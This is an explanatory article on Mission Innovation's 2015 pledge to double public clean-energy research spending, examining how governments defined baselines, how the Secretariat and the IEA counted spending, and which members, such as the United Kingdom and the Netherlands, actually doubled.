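# Mission Innovation's pledge to double clean-energy research spending, and how governments kept it

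## What governments promised in Paris in 2015

Mission Innovation is a voluntary group of governments formed on 30 November 2015, at the United Nations climate conference in Paris, to speed up the development of clean-energy technologies. Each of its twenty founders pledged to "seek to double" its public spending on clean-energy research within five years. Together they supplied about 80 percent of the world's public money for such research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the launch. Mission Innovation later said that six governments had doubled their spending: Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, found that only the United Kingdom had done so. The report used data from the International Energy Agency (IEA),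 an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics.

The doubling pledge was one of three parts of the group's first phase, according to Poponi (2026) in *Mission Innovation*. The others were a platform for sharing information and a loose framework for cooperation built on eight technology groups called Innovation Challenges. Only the doubling pledge had a numerical target. Poponi counts seven members that reported doubling, one more than the six above.

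The founders pledged money for research and development (R&D), the work that runs from basic science to a prototype. Later accounts, including Mission Innovation's own, describe the pledge as covering research, development and demonstration (RD&D). Demonstration means building the first full-scale plants to test whether a technology works outside the laboratory. These plants are expensive, so a government that counts them can report a much larger total without spending more on R&D.

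### Why governments pay for energy research

A company that invents a better battery keeps only part of the gain. Competitors learn from the design, customers get cheaper storage, and where polluters pay little for their emissions, nobody pays the inventor for the pollution avoided. Companies therefore spend less on this kind of research than its value to society would justify, and public money is the usual remedy. The U.S. government gave a similar reason in its plan for the pledge, Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities* for the United States, which described federal funding as important where industry has no strong incentive to invest.

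Another difficulty is that an energy technology can work in the laboratory and still need years of funding before anyone can sell it. Most investors will not wait that long or take the risk. The White House called this gap the "valley of death", a common name for it.

Public funding was in decline when the governments met in Paris. Matthew Hannon, an innovation policy researcher at the University of Strathclyde, examined IEA figures for twelve of the founding members. He reported in *Mission Impossible* (2016) that their public energy RD&D spending fell by almost a third, or $5.5 billion, between 2009 and 2013, one of the sharpest drops in forty years. The same twelve countries had doubled their spending within five years once before, from 1976 to 1980, in response to the 1973 oil crisis. Governments wanted to depend less on OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, and they also tripled their spending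 on fossil-fuel research during those years. A later doubling took twelve years, from 1997 to 2009, and fossil-fuel research grew almost fivefold in that period.

Governments had doubled energy research spending in five years only once before, under the pressure of an oil shock and for a different purpose. They had never tried to do it for clean energy on this scale.

U.S. spending on energy research had fallen far relative to the economy since the 1970s, when it was roughly 0.1 percent of economic output, according to ITIF (2021). ITIF calculated in *Further Energizing Innovation* (2022) that if the Department of Energy's RD&D budget had grown in step with the economy since 1978, it would have been about $30 billion in 2022, more than three times its actual level. The United States, the largest funder, set itself a target of $12.8 billion across all its agencies. Even if it had met that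 target, it would have spent much less relative to the size of its economy than it did in the 1970s.

### The Joint Launch Statement

Governments made the pledge in Mission Innovation's *Joint Launch Statement* (2015), a one-page document with a preamble and four headed clauses. In the preamble, they call clean-energy innovation indispensable, judge its pace "significantly short of what is needed", and say they aim to make clean energy widely affordable.

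Under the opening clause, each country "will seek to double" its "governmental and/or state-directed" investment in clean-energy R&D "over five years". Much of this wording is open to interpretation.

The words "seek to" make this a promise of effort, so a government that asked its parliament for the money and was refused would still have kept its word. Officials tended to drop the qualifier when they described the pledge in public. In its launch fact sheet, the White House wrote that the twenty countries "are committing to double" their investments, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that the United States "will seek to double" its own.

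The phrase "governmental and/or state-directed" is broad enough to include research at state-controlled companies, and the text does not define it. Each government decided for itself what to count. The United States counted only federal spending, not spending by states and cities, as Mojarro (2017) noted in *Accelerating the Clean Energy Revolution*, a presentation on behalf of the group.

The statement doesn't define "clean energy" either. Hannon found that members interpreted the term broadly, to cover almost everything except fossil-fuel plants that release their carbon dioxide freely. Research into burning coal or gas more efficiently could count. The statement also doesn't specify a starting year for "over five years", a base year to measure from, or whether to adjust the figures for inflation.

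Under the rest of the clause, governments were to favour "transformational" technologies when spending the new money, choosing ones that could spread across very different economies, and to design projects that would attract private investors. But each country's portfolio "reflects national priorities", so the founders did not agree on a common research agenda or a division of labour. Under the clause on implementation, they would improve their technology roadmaps and share expertise, while joint research was something they "may" pursue.

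The statement's firmest language about what each government owed the others is in the last clause, where each country "commits to provide, on an annual basis", accessible information about its clean-energy R&D. The founders thus bound themselves more tightly to reporting their spending than to raising it. But they agreed on no common format for the reports and appointed no outside body to check them, and the statement includes no penalty for a government that falls short.

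The pledge also had no legal force. Jane Leggett, an analyst at the U.S. Congressional Research Service, explained a day after the launch that the initiative was related to the climate treaty then under negotiation in Paris but would not be part of it. A year later, Hannon also contrasted the binding Paris Agreement with the voluntary initiative. The only remaining pressure on governments was publicity, since other governments and outsiders could compare their yearly figures.

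### The private partner

In the statement's clause on business, governments commended the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, which launched at the same time. Bill Gates led the group of 28 investors from ten countries, including Jeff Bezos, Richard Branson, Jack Ma, Ratan Tata and Mark Zuckerberg. Leggett (2015), in *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy*, put their combined wealth at $350 billion. The investors offered to fund young companies in the "valley of death", the stage after public research grants run out and before ordinary investors arrive, and to wait longer than usual for a return.

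The coalition was independent of the governments, but the two promises reinforced each other. The investors intended to give priority to countries that took part in Mission Innovation, which gave governments some material reason to join. The strength of that incentive is hard to judge because the statement describes the private capital as coming "at unprecedented levels" but gives no sum. Mission Innovation's *Impact Report* (2019) lists partnerships that the coalition announced in December 2017 with Canada, France, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, and a €100 million European fund that it and the Commission announced in October 2018.

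### Who joined, and when

The founders said they would encourage other governments to join. Four more countries joined, as did the European Commission on behalf of the European Union.

| Date | Governments joining | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2015 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Denmark, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Norway, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sweden, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | 20 |
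| 1 June 2016 | European Commission, for the EU | 21 |
| November 2016 | Finland, Netherlands | 23 |
| May 2018 | Austria | 24 |
| May 2019 | Morocco | 25 |

Indonesia and Mexico later dropped off the list. Neither is among the 23 members in the statement that opened Mission Innovation's second phase in June 2021.

### San Francisco: baselines and plans

The Paris text contained no sums. The members supplied them six months later. In May 2016 Robert Marlay of the U.S. Department of Energy told an IEA expert group what each country had to prepare: a baseline (the yearly spending it declared as its starting point), a base year, a target and a date for reaching it. In *Accelerating the Clean Energy Revolution*, Marlay (2016) put disclosing what the baseline included on a separate list of things to do "to the extent practicable".

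Ministers met in San Francisco on 1 and 2 June 2016. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which covers environmental negotiations, reported that on the first day delegates discussed the group's Enabling Framework, including the criteria for admitting new members, and then announced their baselines and doubling plans (IISD, 2016). The framework became the group's basic rulebook, and the ministers also formed a Steering Committee. Members promised that year to set up an information system covering each government's plans and its progress towards doubling (Mission Innovation, 2021).

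The rules on funding left members as much freedom as the Paris text had. The *Mission Innovation* entry in the Climate Initiatives Platform, an online register of climate programmes, states that each member "independently determines the best use" of its research funds and "defines its own path" to doubling, according to its own priorities, policies, processes and laws. Hannon adds in his summary of the framework that it was not legally binding. He also objected that the same doubling rule applied to countries whose existing effort differed widely.

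Governments used this freedom differently. The United States measured from a single budget year, fiscal 2016, when it spent $6.4 billion. China also chose one year, 2015, and declared 25 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion), according to Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities* for that country. France used its 2012–2014 average of €440 million, according to its own *Plans and Priorities* from Mission Innovation. Germany used its 2012–2015 average of €450 million and aimed for €900 million in 2020, according to Mission Innovation. According to Mission Innovation's figures, Austria, which joined late, started from its 2014–2016 average of €16 million and also set its target for 2020.

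Averaging spending over several years reduces the effect of an unusual year, but it also makes the baseline earlier. The midpoint of France's baseline is 2013, so any growth between then and the Paris conference counted towards a pledge that France had not yet made.

Governments also included different things in their baselines. Australia, for example, left out demonstration, according to Mission Innovation's collection of country reports (2019). While the shared pledge was to double spending, Indonesia's energy minister, Sudirman Said, said in San Francisco that his country would raise its clean-energy research budget ninefold in five years.

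### From $20 billion to $30 billion

The collective target grew by half between the launch and the San Francisco meeting. Leggett's briefing of 1 December 2015 described a doubling to $20 billion a year. In May 2016 Marlay still showed spending rising from $10 billion to $20 billion, but he called the starting figure a rough estimate. It came from IEA data and a survey by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance, and his country-by-country chart had no figures for two of the twenty founders. Two weeks later Mission Innovation (2016) announced a baseline of about $15 billion and a target of around $30 billion by 2021. ClearPath, an American clean-energy policy group, gives the combined baseline as $14.8 billion.

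New members can explain only a little of the increase in the target, although Mojarro's 2017 slides attribute it to them. The EU added about $1 billion a year, according to Mission Innovation, and Finland and the Netherlands joined five months after the announcement. Most of the increase must have come from the founders, whose declared baselines were larger than the outside estimates. The American figure alone rose from "more than $5 billion" at the launch to $6.4 billion by February 2016.

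The American and Chinese baselines together came to $10.2 billion, slightly more than the original estimate for all twenty founders and over two-thirds of the declared total. Reaching $30 billion therefore depended mostly on the United States and China. If neither had increased its spending, the total would have risen by less than a third even if every other member had doubled its own.

### What doubling in five years requires

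If spending grows at the same rate *g* every year, it doubles in five years when (1 + *g*)⁵ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/5) − 1, or 14.9 percent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) on the president's budget rounded this to 15 percent a year. From a start of $15 billion, spending would rise to $17.2 billion, $19.8 billion, $22.7 billion, $26.1 billion and, in the fifth year, $30 billion. Over the five years, members would have spent about $41 billion more than if their budgets had stayed flat.

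The twelve-year doubling that ended in 2009 had needed growth of only about 6 percent a year. The Paris pledge left little room for a slow start. A member whose budget stayed flat in the first year would need growth of 19 percent in each of the remaining four, and a member whose budget stayed flat for two years would need 26 percent in each of the remaining three.

The Mission Innovation statement did not specify whether members should double nominal spending (in the money of the year) or real spending (adjusted for inflation). At 2 percent annual inflation, a budget that doubles in nominal terms over five years buys only 81 percent more.

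President Obama's first budget request after the pledge exceeded the pace needed to double spending on schedule. For fiscal 2017, he proposed $7.7 billion for clean-energy R&D across twelve agencies, about 20 percent above the baseline. Congress still had to appropriate the money, that is, vote to provide it.

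## How the spending was counted

After the San Francisco meeting, governments reported their energy research spending to two bodies, and the totals differ. The Secretariat, the small office that runs Mission Innovation, collected figures from each member based on its own definition of clean energy. The IEA collected budgets from its own member countries and sorted them into common categories. By the Secretariat's count, members' annual spending was $4.6 billion higher in 2018 than at the start. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) put the increase at $2.6 billion, using the IEA count. To double their spending, members had to raise the annual total by about $15 billion by 2021.

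### What members reported to the Secretariat

According to the Climate Initiatives Platform, the Secretariat surveyed members each year about their clean-energy activities and their spending against the baseline. Members reported whatever spending they considered relevant to the pledge, in their own currencies. The Secretariat converted the figures into dollars and added up the increases.

Austria's baseline of €16 million ($18.9 million) covered only the flagship projects in its national energy research programmes. For 2018 it reported €30.4 million ($35.9 million), converted at the same rate of about $1.18 to the euro. The Secretariat used one set of exchange rates for all years, so currency swings don't affect the comparison. But the figures still include inflation, and Mission Innovation mentioned no adjustment for it when it published the members' figures in 2019.

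That publication has full spending tables for fifteen members, arranged by the IEA's technology categories. Six of the fifteen (Austria, the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom) put their entire baseline in a row marked "unallocated" and then broke down later years by technology. France, for instance, gave no breakdown of its €440 million baseline, but in its first year of reporting it listed €97 million for transport and €71 million for solar power. These figures don't show whether French spending on transport research grew, or whether the later totals cover the same activities as the baseline.

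### The base behind the percentages

The Secretariat published its yearly increases in dollars and as percentages. Dividing the dollar increase by the percentage gives the total baseline it used. In the third year, for example, an increase of $4.6 billion was reported as 55 percent, so the baseline was about $8.4 billion ($4.6 billion ÷ 0.55), far below the $15 billion that members had announced in San Francisco.

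| Year of the pledge | Increase over baseline | Increase in percent | Baseline this implies | Percentage needed by then to double in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.1 billion | 12.7 | $8.7 billion | 14.9 |
| Second | $3.1 billion | 38.8 | $8.0 billion | 32.0 |
| Third | $4.6 billion | 55 | $8.4 billion | 51.6 |
| Fourth | $4.9 billion | 60 | $8.2 billion | 74.1 |
| Fifth | $5.8 billion | not given | – | 100 |

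The United States accounts for most of the missing baseline. The U.S. Department of Energy's June 2016 press release, *21 Major Governments and the European Union Announce Efforts*, gives the combined baseline as "nearly $15 billion". The United States had declared $6.4 billion of that, according to ClearPath, which leaves roughly $8.5 billion for the other members. Under President Trump, the country stayed in the group but stopped reporting its spending, according to ITIF. Mission Innovation's web page *United States* gives no baseline or spending figures and describes American activities as "currently under review". The implied baseline also changes slightly from year to year, probably because the list of reporting members changed. In the fourth year, 18 members reported, and Mission Innovation stated their baseline directly, saying that spending had risen from $8.1 billion to $13 billion.

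The percentages therefore describe only the members that reported. The last column of the table assumes equal percentage growth each year. Measured from their own baselines, the reporting members were ahead of that schedule in the second and third years, so Mission Innovation had some grounds for writing in 2019 that members were "on track", though that claim left out the largest funder. *Pay Attention to the Other Paris Climate Agreement*, a commentary published later that year by the think tank ITIF, called the claim true only in "the most legalistic sense", because many governments had declared baselines below what they really spent.

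In the fourth year even the reporting members fell behind. Their combined increase grew by only $0.3 billion, or by $0.1 billion using the Climate Initiatives Platform's figure of $4.8 billion for the third year. This was mainly because China's reported increase fell from $2.6 billion in the third year, by ITIF's conversion, to about $2 billion in the fourth, according to Mission Innovation. The other members' combined increase rose from about $2 billion to $2.9 billion, though newly reporting members may account for some of that.

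Members' yearly spending ended up $5.8 billion above the baseline. Mission Innovation's final summary says they had increased their investments "by USD $5.8 bn annually", which could be misread as a further $5.8 billion every year. The same summary gives $18 billion as the cumulative increase over the five years. The yearly figures in the table add up to $19.5 billion, and the summary contains no explanation for the difference. Steady growth from $15 billion to $30 billion would have produced a cumulative increase of about $41 billion.

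An increase of $5.8 billion is 39 percent of the $15 billion needed to double spending. If the reporting members' baseline was still a little over $8 billion, they had gone about 70 percent of the way to doubling it. A fairer figure for the whole group would include the United States, where spending rose by $2.4 billion between 2015 and 2020, according to later ITIF data discussed at the end of this section. That would bring the total increase to around $8.2 billion, a little over half of what members had promised. This total is rough because the two figures were adjusted for prices in different ways.

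### How the IEA counts

The IEA's database has yearly figures going back to 1974, long before the pledge. According to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2021), that year's edition covered the agency's 30 member countries, the European Union, Brazil and Lithuania. It did not cover China, India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. All four were founders of Mission Innovation, and two were among its largest spenders.

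Governments fill in a questionnaire that divides energy research into seven groups, such as energy efficiency, renewables and nuclear power, with an eighth for money they cannot assign. The IEA aligns its definition of RD&D with the *Frascati Manual*, the international standard for research statistics. Its "low-carbon" total excludes research on coal, oil and gas, except for carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and burying it. The total includes nuclear power and the unassigned money, so a government gets credit for low-carbon research even when it doesn't specify what the money was for.

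To make the years comparable, the IEA then restates each budget in the prices of a single year, using the country's GDP deflator, a price index for everything an economy produces. It converts the result into dollars using either exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for differences in price levels between countries. ITIF chose PPP and 2018 prices for its 2019 report.

ITIF called the IEA database an independent check on Mission Innovation's reporting. The database does not depend on the baselines that members chose, but *From fossil to low carbon* (Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) points out that governments submit the figures to both the IEA and Mission Innovation. The IEA figures also show planned spending, and a ministry may spend less than it budgeted. Some figures arrive late, so ITIF had to estimate 2018 for Australia, Austria, Finland, France and the Netherlands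 from 2017 or an earlier year.

The IEA revised its spending categories in 2011 and did not change them again until after the pledge had ended. In the edition described in the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026), carbon capture is no longer in the fossil-fuel group, and critical minerals have their own group. That edition has added Chile but still lacks China and India.

Using this database, ITIF found that members spent just over $20 billion in 2015, $19.7 billion in 2016 and $22.7 billion in 2018. Spending in 2018 was $2.6 billion higher than in 2015 and $3 billion higher than at its low point in 2016.

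It is less clear which countries the $2.6 billion covers. ITIF described the IEA data as a check on sixteen countries and the EU, but its notes also mention estimates for Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and cite Mission Innovation's country reports as a source. If the total covers only countries that report to the IEA, it includes the United States but not China, while the Secretariat's $4.6 billion does the opposite. The $2 billion gap would then come partly from comparing different sets of countries, and would be a poor measure of how much members exaggerated.

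### Doubling part of a budget

ITIF blamed the gap mainly on the baselines. Many members had declared only part of what they already spent, which ITIF called a "sleight of hand". Italy, for example, spent about €400 million on clean-energy RD&D in 2015 by the IEA's count, but declared a baseline of €222 million. ClearPath made the same complaint and wrote of "a certain amount of gaming".

Suppose a country spends 100 on clean-energy research and declares 40 of that as its baseline. Over five years it doubles the 40 to 80 and lets the other 60 fall to 35. It has doubled its baseline as pledged, but its total spending has risen only 15%, to 115.

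| | Start | After five years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Everything else | 60 | 35 | −42% |
| Total | 100 | 115 | +15% |

By the Secretariat's count, the country has doubled its spending from 40 to 80, while its total has risen 15 percent, from 100 to 115. If prices rose 2 percent a year over that period, the 115 buys only what 104 would have bought at the start. Some of the extra 40 may not be new money, since the government could have moved projects from one heading to the other.

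Doubling part of a budget less than doubles the total, even if the rest is not cut. If a country's baseline covered $40 of every $100 it spent, doubling the baseline and leaving the other $60 unchanged would raise its total by 40 percent. Members' declared baselines came to about $15 billion, roughly three-quarters of the $20 billion that ITIF found they spent in 2015. Doubling those baselines and holding other spending steady would have raised the total by 75 percent, to about $35 billion.

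A narrow baseline wasn't necessarily misleading, because the launch statement let each government define clean energy for itself, and Mission Innovation disclosed that baselines were "often a subset" of the IEA data. According to Mission Innovation, the Secretariat compared the two sets of figures for eight members and found that spending under the pledge made up as much as 70 percent of their public energy research budgets. A government that doubled its solar research with new money still raised its effort, even if its baseline left out other research. A low baseline also didn't guarantee that a government would meet the pledge. Italy reported €211 million in its third year, less than it had started with.

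The Secretariat count does not show whether the rest of a country's clean-energy research budget held up. Austria's spending under the pledge was 90 percent above its baseline by 2018. By the IEA count, its whole clean-energy budget was roughly ten times as large as that baseline and grew by 13 percent between 2015 and 2020, according to ITIF. Both growth figures can be accurate, but the 13 percent figure is the better measure of how much Austria increased its spending on clean-energy research.

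### What counted as clean energy

Members also disagreed about which technologies belonged in the count. Mission Innovation acknowledged that several left out nuclear power or carbon capture, both of which the IEA includes in its low-carbon total. France listed no nuclear research in its reports to the Secretariat. It spent about $2.1 billion on clean energy in 2015 by the IEA's count, several times its baseline of €440 million. Nuclear research probably explains most of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues rank France among the five largest public funders of it.

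Counting nuclear power can change which country ranks first. In the same study, China's government spending on clean energy was slightly higher than that of the United States when nuclear power was left out, and slightly lower when it was included.

Excluding nuclear power from its baseline could make a member's progress look smaller, because the member could not then count any growth in its nuclear research spending towards the pledge. Across all IEA countries, public spending on nuclear research rose by about $1.5 billion between 2016 and 2021, according to ITIF's *Public Energy RD&D Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022). Only spending on energy efficiency rose by more, at about $2.1 billion.

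Counting fossil-fuel research raised the reported spending. China included "cleaner" coal, and ITIF calculated that $1.2 billion of China's $2.6 billion increase went to fossil-fuel technologies other than carbon capture. The IEA's low-carbon total would exclude that money. Without it, the increase the Secretariat reported for the third year falls from $4.6 billion to $3.4 billion. Zhang and colleagues noted that Canada also counted some oil, gas and coal research.

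Governments also differed on whether to count demonstration projects. The IEA asks governments to include them, but Australia left them out of its baseline of A$107 million a year. In the same report to Mission Innovation, Australia described an A$50 million pilot project to ship hydrogen to Japan. A project of that size would have raised its total by almost half if counted in a single year.

Counting state-owned companies, which the pledge's wording allowed, could have changed the totals most. Zhang and colleagues found that state-owned energy companies in Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa spent $17 billion on research and development in 2015. Including them brought the world total for public energy research to $43 billion. Most of the companies' money went to fossil fuels and nuclear power, and outsiders rarely verify what the companies report. The IEA count is also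 inconsistent here, because some countries include state-owned companies in the budgets they submit and others don't, according to the Climate Policy Lab's *Global Public Energy RD&D Expenditures Database*, a Tufts University project that tries to fill such gaps.

### Prices and missing reports

The Secretariat count is not adjusted for inflation, so it overstates growth compared with the IEA count even when both cover the same programmes. At 2 percent annual inflation, prices rise 10.4 percent in five years (1.02⁵ = 1.104), so doubling nominal spending raises real spending by only 81 percent (2 ÷ 1.104 = 1.81). To double real spending over that period, a member would have to raise nominal spending by 121 percent, or 17.2 percent a year instead of 14.9.

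Missing reports can distort the Secretariat's percentages, because when a member sends no figures, its baseline is left out along with its spending. If a government that had cut its research budget didn't report, the percentage for the rest of the group would be higher than if it had. The dollar total can instead be too low, because it omits any increase by a member that doesn't report. American spending, for example, was growing while the United States sent the Secretariat no figures.

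### What the IEA data add up to

ITIF published three assessments of the members' combined progress, and each found them well short of doubling. In the first, from 2018, ITIF analyst Colin Cunliff projected that spending would rise by about 50 percent in five years, as reported in Axios' *Energy research and development pledges are falling short* (2018). ITIF later described this as a forecast that the group would reach only 50 percent of its target, but a 50 percent rise from $15 billion gives $22.5 billion, which is half the promised increase and three-quarters of the $30 billion target.

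The 2019 assessment was gloomier. With the IEA data, ITIF put the rise at 12 percent in the three years after Paris.

The third assessment, published in 2023, covers the full period from 2015 to 2020 and has become the usual evidence that the pledge failed. Its headline finding is that public investment in clean-energy RD&D rose by "only 16 percent". But in the table behind that finding, the annual total rises 27 percent, from $21,083 million in 2015 to $26,798 million in 2020, in 2022 prices and at purchasing power parity.

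The 16 percent is an equally weighted average of the members' percentage changes. The table's twenty changes add up to 323, and 323 ÷ 20 = 16.2. In this average, Chile's fall of 52 percent, from $13 million to $6 million, outweighs an American rise of 36 percent that was worth $2.4 billion. The average reasonably describes how a typical member behaved, but ITIF presented it as the growth in the members' combined spending, which was actually 27 percent.

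Two of the table's twenty rows, Spain and Belgium, don't belong there. Neither country is on the list of members that Mission Innovation published in May 2019, and neither signed the Mission Innovation statement of May 2021. ITIF named Spain as a member in its notes and credited it with meeting the doubling goal by 2021, but Belgium is missing from ITIF's list of members. Removing both rows makes little difference. The total still rises by 27 percent, the unweighted average falls to 15 percent, and the number of members that cut their spending falls from six to five.

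The American row matters much more because it accounts for 43 percent of the increase, but it is also among the less certain rows. ITIF wrote that the United States stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015 and that some substitute figures are available from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. Without the United States, the total in the table rises by 23 percent.

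A real rise of 27 percent in five years averages 4.9 percent a year, about a third of the rate needed to double spending in that time. Growth was still faster than ITIF had found in 2019. If the two assessments are comparable, more than half of the five-year rise came in 2019 and 2020, when growth in the Secretariat's count was slowing. The table leaves out China and India, so it doesn't show how much the whole group's spending grew.

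By 2023 Mission Innovation was quoting the IEA's analysis for its own totals. That year it announced that members had increased their investment in priority areas by 7 percent, or $0.75 billion, since 2021, which implies a starting total of about $10.7 billion. The Secretariat's last detailed count had been $13 billion for 18 members, and ITIF's total for 2021 was $27 billion.

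## Six governments reported to have doubled: the United Kingdom, Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway

Mission Innovation credits six governments with doubling their clean-energy research spending during its first phase, but ITIF's table of IEA data for 2015 to 2020 shows that only one of them did.

| Member | Declared baseline | Spending it later reported | Change by its own count | Change in the IEA count, 2015–2020 |
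|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £200 million (2013–15 average) | £533 million (2019–20) | +167% | +113% |
| Canada | C$387 million (2014–15) | C$787 million (2019–20) | +103% | +56% |
| Netherlands | €100 million (2013–15 average) | €205 million (2018) | +105% | +54% |
| Japan | 45 billion yen (fiscal 2016) | 114.8 billion yen (fiscal 2021) | +155% | +15% |
| Norway | about $130 million (2013–15 average) | about $390 million (end of first phase) | +200% | −1% |
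| Chile | $4.2 million (2015) | – | doubled, by its own account | −52% |

The two counts cover different programmes, and only the IEA's is adjusted for inflation, but inflation explains little of the larger gaps between them. Inflation of 2 percent a year for five years would reduce Norway's tripling, a rise of 200 percent, to a real rise of about 170 percent.

Mission Innovation's own lists vary too. In March 2021, using the fourth year's figures, it named five governments that had doubled their spending, not including Canada. Less than three months later, at the launch of the second phase, Mission Innovation (2021) named eight, adding Canada, Finland and South Korea. By the IEA's count, Finland's spending had fallen by 41 percent and South Korea's had risen by 12 percent. In the summary of its first five years, Mission Innovation names only the six in the table and does not explain the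 difference.

### The United Kingdom

The British government planned to raise its spending from £200 million a year to more than £400 million in the financial year 2020–21. According to Mission Innovation's *United Kingdom Plans and Priorities*, the £200 million baseline excluded spending by the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The emphasis was on "technology readiness levels" 3 to 8, on a nine-level scale of how close a technology is to everyday use. These levels run from applied research to demonstration and leave out most basic science. A wide range of technologies counted, including renewables, smart grids, nuclear power and carbon capture. The government also set aside up to £100 million of its 2020 spending for projects that would help developing countries.

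Some of the UK's money came from the spending review that the chancellor, George Osborne, presented on 25 November 2015, days before the Paris launch. The government said it would double the innovation programme of the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) to £500 million over five years. A written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Energy and Climate Change Research*, gave the sum as £505 million. The review set departments' budgets for several years at once, so DECC did not have to renegotiate the increase with the Treasury each year.

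But the review also cut DECC's budget by 22 percent over four years, according to edie, a sustainability news site. Savings were to come from corporate services and from cheaper contracts for managing old coal and nuclear sites.

Nuclear power had priority for the new research money. World Nuclear News' *UK sets aside funds for 'ambitious' nuclear research and development program* reported that at least £250 million over five years would go to nuclear research. On the day of the review, NucNet's *UK Announces Additional Funding To Help Turn It Into SMR Leader* described the government's aim for Britain to lead in small modular reactors, which are designed for factory production. Environmental groups objected to the balance of spending. In The Ecologist's *Osborne's systematic devastation of the UK's sustainable future*, Sepi Golzari-Munro of the think tank E3G accused the chancellor of "slashing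 renewables and energy efficiency investment, and eliminating CCS funding". Britain counted carbon capture and storage (CCS) among the technologies covered by its pledge.

In July 2016 the government merged DECC into a new Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which took over Britain's role in Mission Innovation. BEIS divided the £505 million among six areas, according to Mission Innovation's *United Kingdom Highlights in 2019*.

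| Area of the Energy Innovation Programme | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 180 | 36% |
| Industrial decarbonisation and carbon capture | 100 | 20% |
| Buildings | 90 | 18% |
| Smart energy systems | 70 | 14% |
| Entrepreneurs and green finance | 50 | 10% |
| Renewables | 15 | 3% |

Nuclear research remained the largest item, though its share was smaller than the 2015 announcements had suggested. Funding for carbon capture resumed on a modest scale. The programme put £7 million into a test facility in Rotherham and helped pay for a plant designed to capture 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at Tata Chemicals in Cheshire. Another £10 million went to a facility near Manchester that stores energy as liquid air.

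This programme was too small to double British spending by itself. Its £505 million over five years came to about £100 million a year, a quarter of the target, and doubling the programme added only about £50 million a year. Yet the British total rose by £333 million, to £533 million in 2019–20, according to Mission Innovation's *United Kingdom Investments*.

Most of the increase must therefore have come from elsewhere in government. UK Research and Innovation, the agency that oversees the country's research councils, had £1 billion in active energy grants. The Department for International Development spent £41 million in 2019–20 on research and demonstration, mainly to bring clean energy to poorer countries. The Department for Transport contributed £1.4 million for zero-emission shipping. The British report does not break down the £533 million by department, so it is unclear which of them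 contributed most to the doubling.

The United Kingdom's 2017 Clean Growth Strategy set out £2.5 billion for low-carbon energy innovation between 2015 and 2021. Mission Innovation's *United Kingdom Highlights in 2020* reported that the government expected to have spent more than £3 billion by the end of that period. The BEIS programme accounted for about a sixth of the £3 billion.

In the March 2020 budget, Britain's chancellor promised to at least double the BEIS programme, and in November the government announced a £1 billion Net Zero Innovation Portfolio for 2021 to 2025. That is an average of £250 million a year, about two and a half times that of the programme it replaced. BEIS budgeted £243 million for its net zero programmes in 2021–22, but this also covered an Advanced Nuclear Fund and trials of hydrogen heating, so the new portfolio started somewhat below its planned average.

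By the IEA's count, British spending rose from $652 million in 2015 to $1,390 million in 2020. The increase of $738 million was the third largest in ITIF's table, after the United States and the EU. Programmes in the British baseline account for only part of this increase. In the fourth year, Mission Innovation attributed 9 percent of its members' combined $4.9 billion increase to Britain, or about $440 million. The two British figures are in different prices, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that spending on research outside the baseline also grew.

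Britain started from a low level. In 2015 it spent 0.022 percent of its economic output (GDP) on clean-energy research, less than half the average in ITIF's table, and ranked 16th of 20. Doubling its spending raised its share to 0.049 percent and its rank to 13th, about level with the United States and roughly half the French share. France would have needed another $2.1 billion a year to double its spending, nearly three times what Britain added.

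A low starting level did not guarantee success, since Australia began by spending 0.0135 percent of GDP and then cut its spending. Britain kept most of its gain after the deadline, spending $1,593 million in 2021 and $1,527 million in 2022 by ITIF's figures.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government joined in 2016 with a plan that already met the target. In Mission Innovation's *Netherlands Plans and Priorities*, it forecast average spending of €237 million a year from 2016 to 2020, against a baseline of €100 million. It described this as a doubling "on the basis of existing commitments", which came from the Energy Agreement for Sustainable Growth it had reached in 2013 with companies, research organisations, local authorities and campaign groups.

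Most of the planned increase was for the later stages of innovation. In 2014 the government had introduced grants of up to €6 million for companies to demonstrate new energy technologies with export potential. From 2016 to 2019 it would add €50 million a year for innovation to make renewable power cheaper. Funding for basic and applied research would stay "at more or less current levels".

The baseline covered the main programmes of two ministries, Economic Affairs and the Interior. The technologies that counted were renewables, energy efficiency, carbon capture and some that cut across these fields, but not nuclear power.

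In 2018 the Dutch cabinet set aside an extra €300 million a year for climate policy, the "Climate Envelope", only part of which was for energy research. Later budgets drew on it for €35–55 million a year of research on renewable electricity and €54–85 million on industry, according to Mission Innovation's *Netherlands Investments*. Buildings, transport and farming also received shares.

The same account puts the Dutch baseline at €112 million instead of €100 million, which affects when the Netherlands passed the target. Mission Innovation's 2019 progress report listed the country as having doubled its spending, based on about €205 million in 2018. That is 105 percent above €100 million but only 83 percent above €112 million.

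ITIF's *The Global Energy Innovation Index* (2019) listed the Netherlands among nine countries that were spending less than in 2015. But in its other 2019 report, ITIF had to estimate the Dutch figure for 2018 from an earlier year. If it did the same for the index, it missed the first year of the Climate Envelope.

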